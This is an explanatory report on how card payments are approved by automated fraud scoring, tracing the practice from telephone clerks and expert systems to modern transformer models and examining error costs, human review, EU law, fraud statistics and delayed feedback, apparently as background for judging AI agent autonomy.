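# Why fully automated card fraud decisions came to be accepted, and whether the same conditions hold for AI agents

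## How a card payment is approved in a fraction of a second

In card payment authorization, the issuer (the bank that gave the customer the card) approves or declines a payment while the customer waits and before money moves between banks. Part of that decision is a judgment about fraud, which is whether the person using the card is entitled to use it. In the 1960s, clerks made that judgment over the telephone, and only for larger purchases. Software now makes it for the great majority of payments, without a person reviewing the individual case before the answer goes out.

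For decades, banks have processed very large numbers of card payments without a person approving each one. This practice is relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by taking a series of actions themselves, such as buying goods or changing software. People disagree about how much these agents should do without someone approving each step.

### One $64 purchase

When a customer buys headphones for $64 from an online shop, the payment involves four parties: the customer, the merchant, the merchant's bank (the acquirer) and the bank that issued the customer's card (the issuer). The payments survey *SoK* (2026) calls this the four-party model. A card network such as Visa connects the two banks and sets the rules and message formats they use.

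When the customer presses "pay", the merchant's payment gateway, the software that collects card details, puts together a request with the card number, the amount, the time and the identity of the shop. Many gateways also compute a fraud score at this point, a number that estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. According to *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025), one such product, Stripe's Radar, weighs payment history, the device and its location, among other things, and merchants can add their own rules for blocking or challenging payments above a certain risk. If the headphone shop's rules block the purchase here, the request never reaches the issuer.

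Otherwise the acquirer sends the request on to the network, which may compute a second score from much broader data, since it carries payments for thousands of banks. Visa (2019) described checking more than 500 risk attributes in about one millisecond. Visa passes its score to the issuer along with the request and does not make the decision at this stage.

The issuer then checks whether the account has enough money or credit for $64. It also runs its own fraud model, which can draw on the cardholder's past spending and the network's score. The issuer's reply, approve or decline, goes back through the network and the acquirer to the shop in a standard message format called ISO 8583.

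All of this must happen quickly, but the scoring itself takes almost none of the time allowed. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European retail bank whose fraud system must finish within 200 milliseconds, including preparing the inputs and explaining the score. In the experiments of *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026), an ordinary laptop scored payments in 3.3 to 4.5 microseconds each, which leaves a bank plenty of time to fetch the cardholder's history or run a heavier model.

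When the customer sees a confirmation, the merchant has been promised payment, but no money has moved between the banks. The banks pay each other what they owe for approved payments later, in settlement. *Think of it as Money* (Stearns, 2007), a history of Visa, describes authorization as a guarantee of payment, available within seconds wherever the card comes from, and gives this as the main reason merchants take cards. The main exception to the guarantee is the chargeback, the networks' procedure for taking a disputed payment back from the merchant.

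### The two errors

The system can make two kinds of mistake. A wrong approval is a fraudulent payment that the system lets through, such as when a thief uses the card number to have the headphones sent to the thief's own address. In a false decline, the system refuses a genuine payment and the shop turns away the real cardholder.

An issuer cannot push both errors down at once without a better score. With a given score, all it can do is choose the threshold above which it refuses, and a simple calculation shows what the choice involves. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if the issuer approves a fraud, and *C* the cost of refusing a genuine customer. Refusing is the cheaper course when

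*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*).

Suppose the whole $64 would be lost if the payment were fraudulent, and a false decline would cost the issuer $8 in fees and goodwill. The threshold is then 8/72, or about 11%, so the issuer knowingly approves a payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent. For a $640 purchase with the same $8 cost, the threshold falls to about 1.2%.

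*C* is hard to measure because much of it is business that customers take elsewhere without telling the bank. Visa cited a survey in which 51% of cardholders affected by false declines finished the purchase at the same merchant with a different card. The merchant kept those sales, but the bank that declined the payment lost them to a competitor and may have lost later ones too.

Weighting payments by their size also has a drawback. In one test on simulated card data, *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* compared a plain fraud score with the same score multiplied by the payment amount, flagging the top 1% of payments each time. The multiplied score caught 99.5% of the fraudulent dollars instead of 99.0%. But the fraudulent share of the flagged dollars fell from 47% to 25%, so catching an extra half a percentage point of fraudulent dollars more than doubled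 the amount of genuine spending flagged.

The European bank handles about 4.2 million card payments a day, of which roughly 0.08% turn out to be fraudulent. On test data, its model caught 83% of the fraud, and 71% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. If those rates hold for an ordinary day, the numbers are roughly as follows.

| | System flags the payment | System lets it through |
|---|---|---|
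| Fraudulent payments | 2,790 | 570 (wrong approvals) |
| Genuine payments | 1,140 | 4,195,500 |

Only some of the 1,140 are false declines, because the bank blocks some flagged payments automatically and sends others to human analysts, depending on the amount and how clear the score is. The table shows why people can describe the same system so differently. About three alarms in ten are false, but because fraud is so rare, only about one genuine payment in 3,700 sets off an alarm.

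### Clerks, floor limits and lists

Approval was much slower for the first bank credit cards. Each merchant had a floor limit, a sum below which it could accept a card without authorization. Above that limit, the merchant had to call for authorization, or the issuer could refuse to pay. Service staff answered these requests by searching through printouts of customer accounts, which could take up to an hour, according to Cryptosmith's *Pragmatic Security*, a summary of Stearns's work. With customers waiting at the counter, some merchants skipped the call, and some wrote an old authorization code on a new sale, which often worked because the banks' systems could not match codes to sales.

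For purchases under the floor limit, the only protection was a list of bad card numbers that the card system sent out at intervals. Some banks took months to clear transactions, so a stolen card could stay off the list for a long time. The issuer had to honor charges on the card until it was listed. Dishonest merchants made up sales just small enough to avoid authorization.

Software replaced a clerk's judgment in some cases, but in many others there had been no check before the sale. Clerks used to decide on large purchases, slowly and from old information. Small purchases, which would often include a $64 purchase today, went through without a decision by anyone at the bank.

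The banks automated the exchange of messages first. The book chapter *Automating Authorization* describes how National BankAmericard Inc., later renamed Visa, put its electronic authorization system, BASE, into production in April 1973, after an attempt to build one shared system for all American charge and credit cards had failed. Response times fell below a minute, and the new systems could reject a sale whose code did not match. According to Stearns, Visa's operation ran entirely on paper in 1970 and almost entirely on electronic messages by 1984.

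### American Express's Authorizer's Assistant

By the late 1980s, computers already handled most American Express charges from start to finish. They referred the rest to human authorizers, such as when a cardholder had not yet paid any earlier charges or when the size or frequency of purchases looked suspicious. The company built the Authorizer's Assistant for these cases. It was an expert system, a program of hand-written rules that imitate the reasoning of experienced staff.

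Kingston (1989), in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the program collected the cardholder's past transactions and other information, suggested polite questions for the authorizer to ask the cardholder by telephone, and recommended granting or declining the charge. Another screen showed the conclusions behind the recommendation and the company policy that justified each one. In validation tests, the program got 96.5% of authorizations right, while human authorizers averaged 85%. Kingston does not explain what counted as right. If the tests scored both against the company's own policy, they would have favored a program written to follow that policy.

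He identified two weaknesses in the program. It could infer nothing from the name of the shop or restaurant, and it could not allow for a cardholder's circumstances, such as having a premature baby in winter. A human authorizer could hear about those circumstances over the telephone and act on them.

Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson (1992), two of them American Express staff, wrote in *The Credit Assistant* that the program resolved some referred charges automatically and sent the rest to an authorizer with its advice attached. They named "referral reduction" as one use of such systems. The Credit Assistant itself was a sister program that helped analysts review risky accounts. When the workload was unexpectedly high, a manager could use its control panel to let it settle more cases without human review.

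Sources disagree by about a year on when the Authorizer's Assistant came into full use. By one account, American Express fully deployed it for US personal and gold cards in 1988, while Dzierzanowski et al. date US-wide production to November 1989. The later date may refer to a wider rollout. The director in charge told Hernandez (*American Express Authorizer's Assistant*, 2001) that the system had run around the clock since the fourth quarter of 1988 and that its original rules were still in production. By then it had more than 3,000 core rules and about 35,000 in all, and it handled the small percentage of requests that would otherwise have needed a person. *AI at AmEx*, a Dr. Dobb's column from about 1992, credited it with doing the work of 700 authorizers.

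### Neural networks from 1992

A hand-written rule can only catch a pattern that someone has already thought of. Mellon Bank's old system flagged any account with more than four transactions in a day, which included holiday shoppers as well as thieves on a spree. An alternative was the neural network, a program that adjusts many internal weights until its output fits a set of past examples, in this case payments already labeled as fraudulent or genuine. The company HNC began selling its Falcon system in 1992, and its competitor Nestor installed a neural network at Mellon soon afterwards.

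In the best-known early test, described in *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network* (1994), Sushmito Ghosh and Douglas Reilly of Nestor trained a network on a large sample of labeled account transactions from a card issuer. The examples covered lost and stolen cards, counterfeits, fraudulent applications, mail-order fraud and cards stolen from the mail. They then tested the network on all account activity from the following two months, which it had not seen. It found about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the rule-based procedures, with about one twentieth of the false alarms.

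The design was sound for its time. Testing on a later period is closer to real use than testing on a random part of the same data, and including all activity kept fraud as rare in the test as it really is. But the system was compared with rules, and if those were as crude as a threshold of four transactions a day, a large improvement would be unsurprising. Reilly was also a vice president of the company selling the system.

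Mellon's experience in daily use supports this. American Banker's 1993 article *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* reported figures from seven months after the installation. Under the old rules, investigators faced up to 1,000 flagged transactions a day, made about 150 calls to cardholders, and found one fraud a week. With the network, they had about 400 flagged accounts a day, made about 120 calls, and found four frauds a day. Calls per fraud found fell from roughly 1,050 to 30. The bank expected its fraud losses for 1993 to fall by 40%, but this was a forecast, and the counts of frauds found leave out any that nobody noticed.

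According to the article, a flagged account under the old system stayed blocked for 11 days before the bank assigned it to an investigator, and the network cut this to two days. So even when people handled every case, accounts were blocked before an investigator looked at them.

Falcon spread quickly. In 1993 it covered close to 25 million accounts for nine large clients, and HNC expected that number to almost triple the next year, when First Data Resources, a large payment processor, was to add most of its 56 million accounts. Falcon rated each account with two models, one built from the fraud records of all HNC's clients and one from the individual cardholder's habits. A small bank could therefore benefit from the records of frauds against other clients.

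### Scoring systems in 2025 and 2026

Issuers have replaced those systems with newer models, but they still compare a number from the model with a threshold. One common type is the gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. The European bank uses this type. It suits payment data, which consists mostly of numbers and categories in a table, and it takes little computation to run.

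The newer type is the transformer, the design behind large language models, trained here on sequences of payments instead of text. *TransactionGPT* (2025) describes Visa's model. It has one component for the relations among some 400 prepared risk features, another for the basic fields of a payment, such as amount and merchant, and a third for the order of payments on an account. Visa's researchers trained it jointly to forecast the next payment (its time, amount, merchant and category) and to detect anomalous payments. It picked the right merchant out of three million almost a third of the time. It beat the production model by 22% on Visa's own measure of anomaly detection and stayed within the company's limits on response time. The model is small, with about 10 million parameters outside its lookup tables and output layers.

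In those experiments, an early version of the model that was given only the sequence of payments, without the 400 prepared features, did about 90% worse than the production model. Much of the system's ability to detect fraud still comes from indicators that specialists designed.

*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) presents another Visa model, which learns from consumer behavior and the network's own signals, such as response codes. *CADENCE* (2026) reports that it was trained on six billion card transactions. Other companies are building similar models. JPMorgan Chase has built a single model that detects fraud, predicts authorizations and handles retries of failed payments. It improved card fraud detection by up to 85.5% over the bank's specialized models, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026). Razorpay, an Indian payments company,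 trained a transformer on four billion payments and runs it on live transactions. The company reported the result in the headline of its release, which Business Standard carried as *8x More International Card Fraud Stopped* (2026). Each company compares its model with its own other systems and measures the results in its own way, so these figures cannot be used to rank the models.

In 1989, Kingston found that the Authorizer's Assistant could not use the identity of the shop, which is now one of these models' central inputs. The models still lack the cardholder's explanation. The headphone buyer may automatically be asked for extra proof of identity, but no authorizer is on the line to hear why this purchase is unusual, and if investigators get involved, it is mostly after the answer has gone out.

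### Four proposed conditions

Four conditions might explain why people came to accept decisions made this way. Fast feedback on errors means that the issuer soon learns, reliably, whether a decision was right. Reversibility means that someone can undo a wrong decision, or make up for its effects, without too much trouble or expense. Limited stakes per decision means that one wrong decision can do only a little harm. Statistical recourse means that standing rules provide a remedy by sharing out losses and correcting error rates across many cases, without anyone having to explain each decision to the person affected.

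## What runs without a person, and in what sense it is tolerated

The four conditions are meant to explain why people accepted fully automated decisions, but "fully automated" and "accepted" need exact definitions first. People call systems "fully automated" even when large staffs work around them, and "accepted" can mean anything from legal permission to approval.

In this report, a decision is fully autonomous if no person reviews the individual case before the decision takes effect. An approval sent to a shop is still autonomous if an analyst looks at the payment an hour later, but not if the shop holds the order until an analyst clears it.

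Under aggregate supervision, people watch error rates and change rules or models, but they do not review each decision before it takes effect. Someone at the issuer chose the threshold above which the $64 headphone purchase would fail, and someone can change it. The American Express manager who let the Credit Assistant settle more cases on busy days was supervising in this way.

### Five layers of control

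In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues described a five-layer fraud system modeled on the one their industrial partner used every day.

| Layer | Who or what acts | When | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal checks | Software | While the customer waits | Refuse the payment |
| Blocking rules | Software, following rules that investigators wrote | While the customer waits | Refuse the payment |
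| Scoring rules | Software, following rules that investigators wrote | Shortly after approval | Raise an alert |
| Learned model | Software trained on labeled payments | Shortly after approval | Raise an alert |
| Investigators | People | Later | Call the cardholder, block the card, change the rules |

The terminal checks mostly establish facts, namely whether the PIN is correct, the card is active, and the account has enough money. The blocking rules are the first layer that assesses whether a payment is fraudulent. The real rules are confidential, so the researchers made up an example, which refuses any internet payment on an unsecured website. Blocking rules have to run quickly, so they use only the few details in the payment request and not the cardholder's history. They also have to be very precise, because every false alarm at this stage declines a legitimate payment.

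A payment that passes the blocking rules is approved. The system adds information from the cardholder's past only after this approval, such as average spending, the number of payments that day and the location of the last purchase. The scoring rules use this added information. In another invented example, a rule gives a payment a fraud score of 0.95 if it comes less than an hour after one on a different continent. The learned model uses the same information but can combine many details in ways that no investigator wrote down. Nobody can edit the model by hand, so it can only be changed by retraining, which usually happens once a day.

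High scores raise alerts, and the investigators work through the riskiest ones. They can check only a few a day, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues built their measure of success around that limit. If investigators can check *k* alerts a day, the alert precision is

(frauds among the *k* riskiest payments) / *k*.

If *k* is 100 and 40 of those payments are fraudulent, the precision is 40%. The ranking below the hundredth payment doesn't affect this figure, because nobody will look at those payments. The researchers preferred to count cards instead of payments, since an investigator who calls a cardholder goes through all the recent payments on that card.

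No person reviews a payment before the system approves it. By the time an investigator sees a wrong approval, the shop already has its answer, but the investigator can still prevent the next fraud on the same card. Investigators influence the first two layers by writing the blocking rules, so each automatic refusal under those rules applies a judgment that a person made earlier about a whole class of payments. Investigators' findings also become training examples for the learned model.

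### Scores that refuse payments directly

In the 2017 system, the learned model never refused a payment in progress, but the European retail bank and merchants that use Stripe's Radar can let a model's score block a payment automatically.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed numbers, using data on 231,362 payments to a large online merchant in the autumn of 2019. A model gave each payment a score from 0 to 1,000. The merchant automatically approved payments that scored under 500 (82.1% of the total) and automatically rejected those above 617 (3.2%). Fraud analysts reviewed the roughly 15% in between, along with some others that the merchant's own rules flagged.

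So the same merchant fully automated its decisions at both ends of the scale and had people review each case in the middle. It could do this because an online shop can hold an order before shipping it. An issuer has to answer while the customer waits, so it has far less room for human review. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of an issuer's refusals come from a learned score and how many from a blocking rule or an empty account.

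The merchant's 3.2% refusal rate is also high. The European bank's model flagged only about 0.09% of payments, and the bank did not block all of those. The populations differ, since the bank's figure includes in-person purchases and the merchant's covers only online orders. Still, a customer's chance of an automatic refusal depends heavily on which company in the chain scores the payment.

### What fraud analysts add to a score

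Two experiments tested what human reviewers contribute, using real past payments from the merchant's review band and the same three professional analysts. In both, the analysts first saw only the payment details, then the details with the fraud score, and finally both with an explanation listing the six factors that had most affected the score.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the first experiment on a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they repeated the test with the band's actual fraud rate of 15%, more payments, and the option to escalate doubtful cases to a senior analyst, as the analysts could in their normal work.

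| What analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: time | 2022: accuracy | 2022: time | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| Details, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 43.0–50.3 s | 80.9–83.2% | 57.7–67.3 s | 9.7–11.6% |

The last column shows the revenue lost to wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Approving a fraudulent payment counts as a loss of three times its value, and refusing a genuine customer counts as a loss of 0.8 times the payment's value. The 0.8 reflects a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times the sale (0.5 + 0.1 × 3).

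The score made analysts faster in both experiments, but it lowered their accuracy in 2021, to no better than chance, and raised it in 2022. In 2022, analysts refused fewer genuine customers than before and caught about as much fraud, but revenue barely changed because missing a fraud cost so much more than refusing a genuine customer. Most of the 28 seconds saved in 2022 came from escalating fewer cases, because the researchers counted each escalation as ten extra minutes.

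With only three analysts, neither result is secure. The analysts also went through the stages in the same order each time, so practice may explain some of the apparent effect of the score.

In the 2022 experiment, the explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions, and explanations built from random or irrelevant facts did about as well as real ones. Analysts nevertheless felt surer with the real ones, reporting that they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with an explanation.

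Neither experiment let the model decide the same payments alone, so neither directly measured what the human reviewer adds. The analysts can be roughly compared with the simplest alternative, approving every payment in the band. That would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any version of the test, but it would have stopped no fraud. If fraudulent and genuine payments had the same average value, it would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue, while the analysts lost about 9%. By this estimate the analysts saved money, but part of the saving depends on the researchers' assumption that every escalated case was decided correctly.

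These were also the hardest cases, on which the model was least certain. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggested that the model was picking up the same signals in the data as the analysts. If so, an analyst who only rereads the screen has little to add. A senior analyst who contacts the customer can learn something that is not in the data, as the American Express authorizers could by asking questions over the telephone. Contacting the customer takes minutes, however, which is longer than a customer at a till will wait.

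### Three meanings of "tolerated"

When people say that society tolerates automated card decisions, they may mean that the law allows them. They may mean that those who could stop the practice (issuers, networks, merchants, regulators and, to a small degree, cardholders who could pay in cash) let it continue. Or they may mean that the practice is justified because its benefits outweigh its harms when compared with a realistic alternative.

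A practice can easily be legal and universal without being justified, so each claim needs its own evidence. Legal texts can show that the practice is legal, and the behavior of the parties can show that it is universal. To show that it is justified, someone has to count both wrong approvals and false declines and compare them with what another system would have produced.

### What EU law allows

The European Union has unusually explicit rules on automated decisions. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It is unclear whether one refused purchase meets that test. A shopper who pays with another card has lost very little, but someone who cannot use their only bank card for a week has a much better case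 that the effect is significant.

DPO Centre's *Article 22* lists three situations in which even a significant decision may be fully automated: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has given explicit consent. The organization must then protect the person's rights. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, this may include a right to human intervention. A bank can meet such a duty by having someone review the case after a refusal, so the decision can still take effect without human involvement.

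Recital 71 of the GDPR, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also says automated decisions should be allowed where EU or national law expressly authorizes them, including for monitoring and preventing fraud and tax evasion. A recital explains a law's purpose but does not itself grant permission, so a bank relying on this point still needs another law that authorizes the decision. The same recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision people should be protected from.

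The EU's AI Act draws a similar line between fraud and credit. Annex III of the Act lists "high-risk" uses of AI, which are legal but must meet requirements that include human oversight. The list includes systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy, except those used to detect financial fraud. The Act therefore normally requires human oversight of a bank's credit model but not of its fraud model.

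In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that limit this exception to systems whose main purpose is fraud detection (DLA Piper, *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems*, 2026). O'Connor (2026), in *High-Risk AI In Financial Services*, adds that there is no matching exception for systems that assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance, even if they can also detect fraud. Some payments companies now train one model for several tasks, and they could no longer count on the exception if they also used that model to rate customers' creditworthiness.

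A company cannot take a system off the high-risk list just by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so does not affect whether it is high-risk, although it can help to show that the system performs only a minor or preparatory task. The exception for fraud detection also depends on purpose and does not require a bank to show that its model makes few mistakes.

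The high-risk rules for listed uses do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives the December 2027 date.

### In use while fraud losses doubled

Americans kept using debit and prepaid cards even as fraud took a larger share of spending. According to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, they made 37.6 billion payments with these cards in 2009 and 100.7 billion in 2023. At the large issuers the Federal Reserve surveys, fraud losses rose from $7.80 per $10,000 spent in 2011 to $17.60 in 2023. Almost all of that rise came by 2021, when losses were already $17.50.

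Issuers did not respond by bringing people back into each decision, and the cost of doing so may explain why. The analysts in the 2022 experiment needed 51 seconds per payment with a score in front of them. At that rate, reviewing every US debit payment made in 2023 would take about 1.4 billion hours, the full-time work of some 700,000 people. At $20 an hour, each review would cost 28 cents, while issuers' total costs for a debit payment averaged 12.7 cents. Issuers also had less reason to act than the total losses suggest, because merchants and cardholders absorbed most of the increase. Their continued use of automated decisions is therefore weak evidence that anyone was satisfied with how well the practice worked.

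It may seem that scoring must have become worse if losses more than doubled. But the loss rate depends on two things, and the Federal Reserve's figures do not separate them. Let *a* be attempted fraud as a share of spending, and *d* the share of attempts that the issuer stops. Then

loss rate = *a* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose that in 2011 criminals attempted fraud worth 78 basis points of spending and issuers stopped 90% of it, which gives the actual loss rate of 7.8 basis points. The 2023 rate of 17.6 could mean that attempts stayed the same and issuers stopped only 77%. It could also mean that attempts rose to 352 basis points and issuers stopped 95%, in which case scoring had improved a great deal. The figures for attempts and the shares stopped are invented, and the published loss rates are consistent with both explanations.

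Remote payments, mostly online, also grew from 9.6% of debit payments in 2009 to 34.4% in 2023, when they accounted for more than half of fraud losses. A thief can make a remote payment with just a stolen card number. This shift explains only part of the rise in fraud, because fraud rates also rose within each kind of payment. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) shows that on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, the fraud rate for in-person debit payments rose between 2015 and 2021, even though American issuers had introduced chip cards in 2015 to reduce it.

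### Fraud rates in Australia and Europe

Hayashi also compared American fraud rates with those in Australia and the European Economic Area, where software authorizes card payments too. For in-person payments in 2023, the US rate was 14.2 basis points on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, compared with 1.0 in Australia and 0.7 in Europe. For remote payments, the American rates were higher than Australia's 19.2 and Europe's 10.3. The American figures cover only debit cards, without prepaid ones, while the foreign figures include credit cards, so small differences would mean little, but the in-person gap of more than tenfold is too large to dismiss for that reason.

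High American losses are therefore not an inevitable result of automated decisions. They may be partly due to how customers prove who they are. Customers on some US networks, such as Star and Pulse, have traditionally entered a PIN, while Visa and Mastercard customers signed. In-person fraud on the PIN networks was 5.1 basis points, about a third of the rate on the others. Both rates come from the same group of large issuers, so the quality of the banks' scoring probably doesn't explain the difference, although the networks may also attract different kinds of purchases.

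For the same reason, the low foreign rates do not prove that Australian and European banks have better fraud models. A chip or a PIN can stop a thief before any model scores the transaction. An issuer can also lower its fraud rate by declining more purchases from genuine customers, and none of these statistics include such false declines. Showing that automated card decisions are justified on balance requires the number of false declines as well as the fraud rate.

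Fraud losses also vary widely between customers. On American prepaid cards, they reached 312.6 basis points in 2023, which is more than $3 for every $100 spent and almost 18 times the overall rate. Automated approval may be worth its cost to the average debit cardholder, but that argument is much weaker for someone who keeps their money on a prepaid card.

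## Feedback: how the system learns whether it was right

Verification latency is the time between a decision and reliable knowledge of whether it was right. Even when this time is short, feedback can be rare, often wrong, or available only for some decisions. A weather forecaster has none of these problems, because everyone can see the next day whether it rained, whatever the forecast was. A card issuer gets a huge amount of feedback, but much of it comes late, some of it is false, and for most refused payments the issuer never gets any.

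### Where the answers come from

The quickest feedback comes from customers. When a payment looks suspicious, many banks ask the customer by text message or app notification whether they made it, and a reply may take only minutes. If the bank refused the payment and the customer confirms making it, the bank learns that it was a false decline. But banks ask only about payments they already suspect, and some customers don't reply.

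Calls by investigators, who label a card's recent payments as fraudulent or genuine, are slower and much rarer. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day, while the larger of their two datasets averaged about 185,000 payments a day.

Some online merchants have their own reviewers. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes fraud detection at Microsoft and puts the delay for manual review at several minutes to a few hours. The paper calls reviewers' decisions subjective but treats a rejection as strong evidence of fraud.

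When investigators miss a fraud, they usually learn of it only if the cardholder notices a strange charge and disputes it. How long this takes depends on how often cardholders read their statements, and the paperwork adds time. Merchants wait longest, and according to Mao and colleagues, weeks or months can pass between a cardholder's dispute and the merchant's receipt of the chargeback.

The system records any other approved payment as genuine if nobody has disputed it after a set period, such as a month. This is nearly always right, because nearly all payments are genuine, but every mistake is a fraud labelled as genuine. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent and cardholders overlook one fraud in ten, only 0.02% of the "genuine" labels are wrong, but those labels cover a tenth of all fraud. A model trained on these records learns to treat those payments as harmless.

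*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) tested how far a company can rely on this assumption, using 12 million card payments from 60 days. Each day, the researchers labeled 1,000 random unchecked payments as genuine without waiting. At a fraud rate of about 0.2%, roughly two of the 1,000 labels would be wrong. The extra labels still raised the share of frauds among the 100 riskiest payments by 5.84%. The researchers also tried using five of the 100 daily checks on random payments instead of the riskiest ones. That made the results worse, probably because a random check almost always finds a genuine payment.

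### How long the answers take

In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured the delay between the first fraud on a card and the moment the card was blocked in a working fraud detection system. Only about 1% of the compromised cards were blocked within an hour and about 30% within a day. Most of the rest were blocked within a week or ten days, and cardholders reported some frauds weeks later.

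Ten days is a long time at the rate banks make these decisions, though it may be quick for a bank. The European retail bank described earlier handles 4.2 million card payments a day, so it would decide on another 42 million in that time. The figures probably also make the system look better than it is, because they include a card only if someone eventually discovered the fraud.

Thieves use this time to make more payments. Within a day of the first fraud, more than 90% of the compromised cards had at least one more payment and about 70% had at least three. Some of these payments were presumably the cardholder's own, but many followed the first fraud almost at once, which fits investigators' experience that thieves use a card as often as they can before it stops working. Since about 70% of the cards were also still unblocked after a day, at least 40% must have been unblocked and used at least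 three more times.

Later payments can help show whether an earlier one was fraudulent. A first payment abroad may look suspicious, but if the next few come from the same area, the cardholder is probably traveling. A rapid series of purchases suggests fraud instead. In a study of more than 30 million payments, a model that could use both earlier and later payments detected fraud better than models limited to earlier ones. Such a model can help a bank block a stolen card sooner, but it can't help with the decision on the original payment, which the shop needed at once.

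### Recent answers and complete answers

An issuer has two sources of data for retraining its model, and both are poor. Investigators' answers are recent but cover only payments that already looked risky. Labels based on whether the cardholder disputed a payment cover all approved payments, but they describe fraud as it was a week or more ago.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how best to use both investigators' answers and the labels that arrive later. They replayed, day by day, more than 75 million online payments that European cardholders made between 2013 and 2015. Each day, simulated investigators checked up to 100 cards and returned their answers immediately, while the labels for all payments arrived after seven days.

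The researchers trained one model only on 15 days of investigators' answers and another only on eight days of delayed labels. They then averaged the two estimates of the probability of fraud:

fraud score = 0.5 × *P*(feedback model) + 0.5 × *P*(delayed model).

They compared this with a single model trained on all the labels pooled, and with an ideal model given the true label of every payment from the past week, which no real issuer could know. The last column of the table gives the probability that a model scores a random fraudulent payment above a random genuine one.

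| Training data | Fraudulent cards found per 100 checks, 2013 | Same, 2014–2015 | Ranking of all payments, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate models, averaged | 35 | 37 | 0.94 |
| Investigators' answers only | 32 | 32 | 0.87 |
| Every recent payment, correctly labeled at once (ideal) | 25 | 30 | 0.96 |
| All available labels in one model | 22 | 25 | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 21 | 25 | 0.94 |

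The ideal model used seven days of payments and the delayed model used eight, so they differed mainly in how old the data was. A week's delay therefore meant catching about four or five fewer fraudulent cards for every 100 checks.

More surprisingly, the model trained only on investigators' answers found more fraudulent cards than the ideal one. It had learned from the suspicious payments, which investigators most need help telling apart. It was much worse at ranking ordinary payments, as the last column shows. When the researchers pooled all the labels, the advantage disappeared because the ordinary payments far outnumbered the investigators' answers.

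With a standard correction for unrepresentative data, the feedback model found 26 fraudulent cards per 100 checks in 2014–2015, compared with 32 without it. The correction gives less weight to examples that were especially likely to enter the sample, but here those were the payments most likely to be fraudulent.

In another test, the researchers lengthened the delay to 15 days and gave the models about twice as many days of data. The averaged models found 38 fraudulent cards per 100 checks, slightly more than before. The longer record of investigators' answers made up for the longer delay.

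The simulated investigators took their answers from stored labels, so they never misjudged a case as a real investigator might, and they could not discover a fraud that everyone had missed. The experiment provides good evidence about how to learn from wrong approvals, but none about false declines, because the data contained only authorized payments.

### What happens after a refusal

If the system refuses the $64 headphone purchase, no charge appears on the cardholder's statement, so there is nothing to dispute. The bank's records look the same whether the buyer was a thief or the cardholder.

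Some genuine customers complain. Mao and colleagues note that a refused customer can contact customer service, whose final decision can help the company evaluate and improve its model. But a customer who pays with another card has little reason to call, so complaints give only a minimum count of false declines.

Mao and colleagues also list the system's own refusals as feedback that arrives almost immediately but may be unreliable. A model trained to treat its refusals as proven frauds would learn to repeat its mistaken refusals.

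The missing outcomes also damage later models. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's Radar, Manapat imagined a company that blocks every payment scoring above 50 and trains a replacement model by the same method a year later. The replacement performs much worse because its training data contains no outcomes for the payments the first model blocked, which were the ones it rated most likely to be fraudulent. People often blame changes in fraudsters' tactics, and Manapat agreed that tactics change, but he did not think this explained such a large drop.

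The remedy Manapat described is to let through a small, random share of the payments the model would otherwise refuse, then see which ones customers dispute. In his example, the company allows 60 days for disputes to arrive before it uses the data.

Suppose an issuer's model flags 10,100 payments. The issuer approves 100 of them, chosen at random, and refuses the other 10,000. Two months later, 30 of the 100 have turned out to be fraudulent and 70 genuine. Because only chance decided which payments went through, the 100 should resemble the 10,000, so roughly 7,000 of the refusals probably hit genuine customers. The 95% margin of error on the share is about

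1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.09,

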